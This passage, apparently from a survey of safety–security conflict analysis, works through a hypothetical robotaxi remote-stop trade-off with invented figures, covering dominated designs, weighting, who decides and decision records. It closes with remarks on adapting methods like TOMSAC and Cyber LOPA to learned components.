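SAFT-GT could miss a conflict like the one on the pipeline. It stops counting a weakness once engineers have patched it, so a patch normally appears to reduce risk. The patch's side effect would show up only if someone had included it in the fault tree or if it changed the data connections that the tools track.

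### Choosing a remote stop for a robotaxi

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a company finds that checking who sends a stop command delays its robotaxis' response, and its engineers propose four designs.

| Design | Delay before the car responds | Forged stops a year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 seconds | 10 |
| B | 3 seconds | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 seconds | 1 |
| D | 3.5 seconds | 0.5 |

B is both faster and more secure than D, so the company can reject D without deciding how much either quality matters. Decision analysts say that B dominates D. None of A, B and C dominates another, so to choose among them the company must judge how bad delays are compared with forged stops.

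One way to express this judgment is to say that each second of delay is as bad as k forged stops a year. Each design then gets the score

k × delay + forged stops a year,

and the lowest score is best.

| Design | k = 0.1 | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 10.2 | 12.0 | **30.0** |
| B | **0.4** | 3.1 | 30.1 | 300.1 |
| C | 1.0 | **1.4** | **5.0** | 41.0 |
| D | 0.9 | 4.0 | 35.5 | 350.5 |

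B is best if k is below about 0.35, C if k is between 0.35 and 45, and A if k is above 45. People whose estimates of k differ by a factor of 100 may therefore still agree on C.

The company can estimate k from the harm involved. Suppose it sends 20 genuine emergency stops a year, and each second of delay adds 10 units of harm per stop, or 200 units a year. If a forged stop causes 5 units of harm, as an ordinary needless stop did in the earlier example, k is 200/5 = 40. If a forged stop causes 500 units because attackers choose where the car stops, k is 0.4. C is narrowly best in both cases.

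The result is more sensitive to the number of forged stops. If attackers manage five a year under C instead of one, C is best only when k is between about 1.9 and 25. A would then be best for a k of 40, and B for a k of 0.4. The delay is easy to measure on a test track, but the number of forgeries depends on attackers, who may try harder once they learn how the system works.

Weights without units can mislead. Many scoring sheets rate each design from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) on every criterion and then average the ratings. If the company compares only A and B this way, each is best on one criterion and worst on the other, so they tie at 0.5. Adding D, which has a longer delay than B, lowers B's score to 0.42. B then wins only because the list includes a design that nobody would choose. The company can avoid this by removing dominated designs before scoring and by stating its weights in real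 units, such as forged stops per second of delay.

Weights can only rank the designs already on the list, but engineers can add a better one. For example, they might propose a car that starts to slow down as soon as it receives any stop command, but stops completely only after checking the sender. A genuine command would then take effect almost at once, and a forged one would cause a brief slowdown, unless the attacker kept repeating it.

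### Who decides and what to record

Choosing k means weighing harms to different people, so it is not a purely technical question. A pedestrian trapped under a car suffers from the delay, while a forged stop mostly affects the passenger, other traffic and the company. If the company sets k alone, it may give too little weight to people who are not its customers. A regulator could limit this problem by setting a maximum delay. A limit of one second would rule out B and leave the company to choose between A and C.

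Neither the company's safety team nor its security team should decide alone. Johnson and Kelly argue that a specialist in one field is unlikely to have the oversight and authority to judge effects in the other, and may be overconfident about them. They also doubt that a single number can capture both kinds of risk, because it discards information about uncertainty. Reporting the range of k for which each design is best keeps some of that information. A manager responsible for both teams could decide after seeing those ranges and any objections.

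*Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* recommends basing an unavoidable compromise on the assessed risk and the priorities that the people concerned have agreed on, and recording the reasons. Pereira and colleagues have the teams keep a joint "dossier" of constraints, conflicts and measures. The record for the robotaxi might look like this.

| Entry | Content |
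|---|---|
| Conflict | Checking the sender delays a genuine stop |
| Decision | C, because it is best for any k between 0.35 and 45 |
| Value judgment | k is between 0.4 and 40, with the name of the manager who accepted this range |
| Remaining safety risk | At 30 mph, a car travels about 5 meters before it responds |
| Remaining security risk | About one forged stop a year |
| Extra protection | The car does not stop on rail crossings, and staff get an alert about repeated commands |
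| Review | After a second forged stop within a year, or a change to the software that handles stops |

The entry on extra protection follows a suggestion in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* that a team resolving a conflict in favor of safety or security can add a layer of protection for the other. The review condition matters because design C has little margin. When k is 40, it is no better than design A once there are two forged stops a year. If forged stops average one a year, two or more would occur by chance in about a quarter of years, so a second forgery in a year is a reason to review the choice but not to switch designs automatically.

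Johnson and Kelly warn that a transparent safety argument can show attackers where a system is weak. The company could therefore publish the decision and the remaining risk but restrict access to the details of how the car checks commands.

### Use with learned components

The published examples of these methods concern a platoon's radio link, a revolving door, a pipeline, a chemical reactor and a drone's control software. None focuses on a learned component. Def\Con, which predicts conflicts between defenses, was designed for learned models, but it does not cover the system that uses the model, such as a car or a hospital.

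TOMSAC would probably be the easiest to adapt, because people fill in the matrices and can mark an X for any reason. An image filter that protects a pedestrian detector from tampering might get an X because it also hides some pedestrians at night. But the team would have to recheck the mark after each retraining.

Searching for shared signals could also help, since the filter and the detector both use the camera image. The logical methods fit less well because they treat an action as either happening or not, while a filter may only make the detector miss slightly more pedestrians.

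Cyber LOPA and SAFT-GT would need new data to cover attacks on machine learning. For example, neither the attack paths in Cyber LOPA nor a list of known software weaknesses would include a sticker placed on a stop sign to fool a detector. Engineers could add this attack by hand, but they would need to estimate how often people will place such stickers and how often the current version of the detector will misread the signs. They can measure the misreading rate with printed stickers on a test track.
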